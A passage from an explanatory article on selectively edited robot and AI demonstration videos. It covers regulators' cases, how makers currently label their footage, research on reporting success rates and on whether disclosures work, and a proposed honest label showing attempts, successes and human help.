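| Rytr, FTC | A tool that could write fake reviews | Neither | The FTC cancelled its order |

Only the Gemini and Apple disputes concerned films, and none of the FTC's cases in the table did. Claims made in words are easier to challenge because a regulator can test a figure such as 98% accuracy, whereas a film of one success contains no figure to test. The FTC would first have to establish what viewers took the film to promise. Its staff may also have judged, reasonably, that people who had lost their savings to an income scheme needed help sooner than people who had watched a flattering video.

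None of these cases has led to a ruling on a genuine but selectively chosen AI video. The FTC's cases against Evolv, Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI all ended by agreement, and the case against Apple will too if Wise approves the settlement. Clarkson and colleagues told her that there were few trial court opinions on AI products and "virtually no appellate court opinions". The nearest precedent is the litigation over Apple's first Siri commercials, which Apple won.

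The NAD appears to be stricter. According to Fleischaker, one of its recurring criticisms of AI advertising is that demonstrations imply a level of performance the AI "cannot consistently deliver". The Siri buyers lost with nearly the same argument, and the criticism fits the table robot's film exactly. The NAD cannot fine a company or order it to take down a film. But the buyers' lawyers in the Apple Intelligence case quoted the NAD's "Available Now" finding in their complaint, so a company that loses before the NAD may have the finding used against it in court.

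## What should a company disclose, and do disclosures work?

A company can address the NAD's criticism in advance by telling viewers how often its product does what the film shows, but few do. Companies' labels mostly cover how they made the footage, including whether a person was steering, whether the film runs at normal speed and whether it has cuts.

### What companies label now

On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers for any statement, in the video or on the maker's own page, that the robot was acting by itself.

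| Maker | Videos | Autonomy label |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 | States that the robot is autonomous |
| AGIBOT | 1 | Covers part of the video |
| Boston Dynamics | 3 | None |
| Unitree | 1 | None |
| UBTECH | 1 | None |
| 1X | 1 | Not checked, because there were no captions to read |

Ten videos are too few to give a rate for the industry, and all three clear labels came from one company. None of the videos states that a person is steering, which could mean that nobody was or that the makers preferred not to mention it. Token Runner points out that a label records only what the maker claims.

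After the criticism of its Gemini film, Google began to label its editing. When it introduced Project Astra in May 2024, it stated that the demonstration film had two parts, each captured in a single take and in real time. This ruled out shortened waits and answers stitched together from different runs. Google did not say how many takes it had made, and a viewer could easily think "single take" meant the only recording rather than one unbroken recording.

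In February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a program that continues a text it is given, and printed the number of tries beside each published sample. A news story about unicorns that spoke English took ten tries, a rant against recycling took 25, and several others took one. OpenAI admitted that it had also hand-picked which samples to publish. It estimated that on subjects common in its training data, the program produced something reasonable about half the time. If the staff stopped at the first good result, ten tries meant nine failures, so readers could judge both what GPT-2 could do and how reliably. OpenAI's 2024 launch page for Sora gave no such figures.

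### What researchers ask one another to report

Robotics researchers see a similar problem in one another's papers. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) says that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions, what counted as success or how the robot failed. It recommends reporting all of these, with a statistical analysis.

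In one example from their own work, three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the empty cup and tip it over while putting it down. Two thought the run had failed and one thought it had succeeded. In another test, two control programs folded shirts with similar success rates of 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A company that tested from only the three easy positions could truthfully report a 100% success rate.

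One of the shirt-folding programs succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the researchers rearranged their lab, it failed all eight runs from the same positions. This is the most worrying result for a buyer, because a buyer's home differs from a film studio far more than the rearranged lab differed from the original.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that the person who trains the robot not test it, because trainers learn how to set up a scene so that the robot does well. The crew of a marketing film has the same knowledge and a strong incentive to use it.

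A newer proposal covers robots directed by general-purpose AI models. Grid Robotics (2026), in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, wants every published result to come with a "harness card". The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and checks. The card has seven items:

- the AI model, its version and how much reasoning it may do
- the harness, including its prompts, stored skills and memory
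- the robot and the way the software controls it
- what the system can observe, including any information a real robot would not have
- whether the world pauses while the model thinks
- the number of runs, with margins of error
- the rate and definition of human interventions

Results collected by Grid Robotics show how much these details matter. Published scores for one model, GPT-6 Astra, on the RoboDojo benchmark range from 22% to 85%, depending on the guidance, tools and time the testers allowed. Another system's success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers applied the benchmark's step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after the limit.

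Households won't read a harness card, but both proposals include the facts a buyer needs: how many attempts the company made, under what conditions, how it defined success, and how much help the product had.

### A clip and a success rate from the same test

On 17 September 2026 Figure published both kinds of evidence about its humanoid robot. The company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted a clip on X and wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the robot was doing chores without any new training. In an archived copy of the thread, that post has 1.4 million views, a second with four hours of footage has about 219,000, and a third with a link to the detailed write-up has about 39,000. None of the three includes a success rate.

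*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the Helix 2.5 write-up, lists the results for each chore. Figure compared two versions of its control software, one first trained on Index, the company's collection of recordings of people doing everyday things, and one without that training.

| Chore | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
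| Making the bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last success rate as 9%, but its chart shows 35 successes in 420 attempts, which is 8%. A robot got no credit if it finished only part of a chore or needed a person to step in for safety. Attempts also had time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

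The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had trained a separate version of the software for each chore elsewhere.

The clip shows that the robot can do chores in a stranger's home, but the table shows that it leaves the living room unfinished three times out of five. If the results for the three chores were independent, a household that asked for all three every day would get them all done on about one day in six. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, suggests that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. Figure's robot falls short of that reliability, though *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that its performance improved steadily as the company added data.

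A success rate can also understate how useful a robot is. Figure counted a room with 14 of 15 toys put away as a failure. A robot that dealt correctly with each toy about 94% of the time would clear a room of 14 toys only about 40% of the time, but many owners wouldn't mind picking up the last toy themselves. So a company should publish its definition of success with the rate, because without it readers may underrate a useful machine or overrate a poor one.

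Figure ran this test itself, chose the homes, chores and time limits, and published the scores. It also has a commercial interest in the comparison between the two versions, because Index is its own project. But Figure probably did not invent the results, since they include a score of only 40% for tidying a room. Attempts in the same home are not fully independent, so 420 attempts in 30 homes give a less precise result than 420 attempts in 420 homes would. Figure's own conclusion was modest, and Token Runner quotes its statement that "The point is not that general humanoid robotics is solved."

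### Do people use a disclosure once they have seen it?

Mutual fund advertisements in the United States carry a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results. In seven experiments, Johnson and colleagues found that the warning doesn't work and identified the reason. In the first experiment, 167 people chose between two funds with the same average return. One had risen steadily for four, seven or eleven quarters, and the other had gone up and down. The longer the rise, the more people preferred the rising fund, and the warning made no difference.

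Most people who saw the warning (81%) recognised it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. They took it to mean that past performance is a helpful but uncertain guide, whereas the intended message was that it is hardly a guide at all.

Johnson and colleagues then wrote a blunter warning, which cited scientific research that funds do no better than luck and concluded that their "past performance is irrelevant". In an experiment with 120 people, those who saw the usual warning rated their likelihood of buying at 6.59 on a nine-point scale, and those who saw the blunt one rated it at 5.68. Moving the warning from the bottom of the advertisement to the top had no reliable effect on these ratings. A further experiment with 86 university employees, most of whom had invested in funds, found a similar difference (5.23 against 4.29).

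Strong wording alone did not help. Another version gave a good reason not to buy, citing research that funds tracking the whole market do better in the long run, but it worked no better than the usual warning. Johnson and colleagues think a disclosure has to contradict the mistaken belief directly.

These were small experiments about imaginary purchases, and a warning can put people off a product without giving them an accurate view of it. One experiment avoids the second problem because both funds carried the same warning. People preferred the fund with the longer run of gains when the warning had the usual wording, but were nearly indifferent when it was blunt. The blunt warning therefore changed how people used the evidence and didn't just make them dislike funds.

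Disclosures such as "selected footage" and "results may vary" resemble the standard investment fund warning that past performance does not guarantee future results. Viewers can read and accept them and still believe that the robot in the video usually works.

A vague disclosure can leave people worse off than no disclosure. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Another student, who had examined the jar closely, gave each of them written advice. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough,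 and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, or they may have felt less obliged to be honest with someone who had been warned. Similarly, a robot company that labels its film "selected footage" may feel free to publish the best of 50 takes where it would otherwise have stopped at five. Viewers would then need to discount the film much more, but they could not judge by how much unless the label also gave the number of takes.

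### What "clear and conspicuous" means

The FTC expects a disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous" when an advertisement would mislead people without it. Its Guides on endorsements define this as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The disclosure must appear in the pictures if the advertisement makes its claim there, and in both pictures and sound if the claim uses both. Text must stand out through its size, contrast, position and time on screen. Online, the disclosure must be unavoidable. Nothing else in the advertisement may contradict it. The FTC also writes similar definitions into its orders against companies that did not use endorsements.

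The fund warning shows why the definition requires a disclosure to be both clear and conspicuous. Four in five people noticed the warning, but they misunderstood it. Figure's write-up is clear but was easy to miss. The post in its thread that linked to the write-up got about one view for every 36 views of the main clip, and not everyone who saw the link will have followed it.

The FTC also tells advertisers that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one. A video whose title calls a teleoperated robot "fully autonomous" would still be deceptive even if small print mentioned the operator.

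### A label for the table robot

Suppose the company with the table-clearing robot wants to publish its one clean take and be honest about it. Of its 50 attempts, three succeeded. It could keep these three lines on the screen throughout the film and have a narrator read them at the start:

1. "Our robot cleared the table in 3 of 50 attempts. This is one of the 3."
2. "Nobody steered or helped the robot in this attempt."
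3. "Normal speed, no cuts."

It could print the other four beside the film, where people can read them without clicking:

4. "Success means that everything reached the kitchen counter within 15 minutes, with nothing broken or spilled."
5. "We decided on 50 attempts in advance, made them in ten homes that were new to the robot, and counted them all."
6. "In the 47 failures, the robot dropped or spilled something 21 times, stopped 18 times and needed a person's help 8 times."
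7. "This is the model on sale, with the software that customers receive."

The first line matters most because it gives the number of successes as well as attempts. Its second sentence sounds redundant, but a similar reminder helped the participants in Enke's experiment. The line has to appear on screen in the video itself because people repost clips without the description. For Figure's living-room footage, the equivalent would be "Our robot tidied the whole room in 56 of 140 attempts."

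The second line avoids the word "autonomous" because some viewers take it to mean that nobody was steering and others that nobody stepped in. The labels in 1X's NEO film disappear when an operator takes over. This line should instead read "A person is steering this robot" for as long as that is true.

The third line matters least, since a slow robot may still be useful to someone who is out all day. It is there because viewers often can't judge the speed. Rivière and Denain could not tell exactly how slowly one company's robot put earphones into their case, because the film's playback speed kept changing.

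The fourth line stops the company from counting a cleared table as a success when there is a broken glass beside it. It also lets readers make allowances for a rule that seems too strict, as Figure's rule about toys may be.

The fifth deals with two ways of improving the score without lying. A company could stop counting after a lucky streak or test the robot in the kitchen where it had practised. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot can cope with new objects or places unless its maker has explicitly shown it doing so. The experience with the rearranged lab supports this advice.

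The sixth helps a household decide whether it can accept the failures. A robot that stops halfway wastes a few minutes of its owner's time, while one that drops glasses near a toddler is dangerous. The seventh rules out what Tesla did in 2016, when it filmed a version that customers couldn't buy.

The label leaves out the margin of error. Three successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 1% and 17%, but a household that wants a clear table would make the same decision at either rate. A company claiming 45 successes in 50 would have more reason to include the margin.

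### Other ways to show that a product works

A label still depends on the company's honesty, but a company can avoid relying on trust by letting the public watch trials it has announced in advance. On 13 May 2026 Figure began a live stream of its humanoids sorting packages. According to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run*, the company had planned to run for eight hours and then kept going. Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) reports that the robots sorted more than 100,000 packages in 81 hours with no remote operator.

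Nobody could pick the best hour of that stream afterwards, and anyone patient enough could count the mistakes. But the software restarted itself when it got stuck, so the claim of "no human intervention" did not rule out failures. The robots also did one job in one place that Figure had set up for them. A roboticist quoted by Machine Herald fairly considered it more of a "science project" than commercial proof, though the stream was much better evidence about package sorting than a one-minute clip would have been. Outsiders can also measure things in long footage that they can't measure in a short clip. From an earlier one-hour uncut film of the same kind of work, Rivière and Denain estimated that Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

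Announced trials also have a weakness, because the company can rehearse in private for months and announce a trial only when it expects to succeed. This does less harm than hiding failed takes, because a robot that has become reliable enough for the company to risk a public trial is reliable at that task.

Letting people use the product works well as a check on software demonstrations. Someone who doubts a video of a chatbot can type in the same question, and thousands of users will soon find the weak points. Robots are harder to share, and a visitor who tries one for ten minutes sees only a tiny sample of its performance. Hands-on use also does not reveal hidden workers, such as those Nate allegedly used.

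The best evidence comes from independent tests, provided the testers choose the tasks and can publish whatever they find. Evolv's "fully independent" report did not meet the second condition. Results also depend on who decides when a task is complete. Grid Robotics describes researchers who stopped telling two AI systems whether they had succeeded, so the systems had to judge for themselves when they had finished. One system's average score on ten simulated tasks fell from 83.2 to 63.5, and the other's fell from 42.0 to 26.1.

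Independent tests are slow, however, and someone has to pay for them. Robots also change quickly, so a thorough test may cover a version the company no longer sells. Even Rivière and Denain, who don't sell robots, had to rely largely on companies' films, published papers and interviews. Better labels would therefore help independent reviewers as well as buyers.

### Cost, clutter and false labels

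A company that has filmed 50 takes already knows how many worked, so it can fill in the first line of the label at no expense, though the number may be embarrassing. Proper testing costs more. Fifty attempts of up to 15 minutes each take up to 12.5 hours, plus the time needed to lay the table again, but this is a small expense compared with a launch film. Figure's test was much larger, with 840 attempts across the two versions of its software. Few start-ups could afford a test that size, but they don't need one. A start-up that has not tested its robot can truthfully write "We have not measured how often this works".

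The three lines on the screen total fewer than 30 words, so clutter is a smaller concern than the risk that people would stop reading labels if every robot video had one. It would make sense to expect the full label only when the company is taking orders or deposits, or raising money from the public. For a clip of a laboratory robot doing a backflip, "research prototype, success rate not measured" would be enough.

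The most serious objection is that outsiders can't check the numbers. The company could write "48 of 50" under the same clip whatever the true count was. But this would be an outright lie, which the companies in most of the disputes described earlier had avoided. Nikola defended itself by saying it had never claimed its truck was moving under its own power. If it had been required to state what was moving the truck, it would have had to either tell the truth or lie. In the experiment with the imaginary used car, people were more willing to mislead the buyer with true statements than to lie, so some people who would publish a misleading film would probably not publish a false number.

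A false number is also easier to punish, because the company's own test records would contradict it. Customers with the robot at home would notice if it failed most of the time.

A company could still cheat within the rules by holding 500 unrecorded rehearsals before the 50 runs that count, or by classifying a bad run afterwards as a technical fault. Keeping the footage of every attempt would make this riskier and announcing the trials in advance would make it harder, but neither would stop a company determined to cheat.

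Few companies would disclose first, for the competitive reasons Carr gave, but a rule for everyone need not come from a government. The websites that carry most robot videos could impose one, as Steam did for game screenshots. YouTube already requires uploaders to declare paid promotions and realistic scenes made with AI. It could also ask companies that sell a product how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and show the answer on the video.
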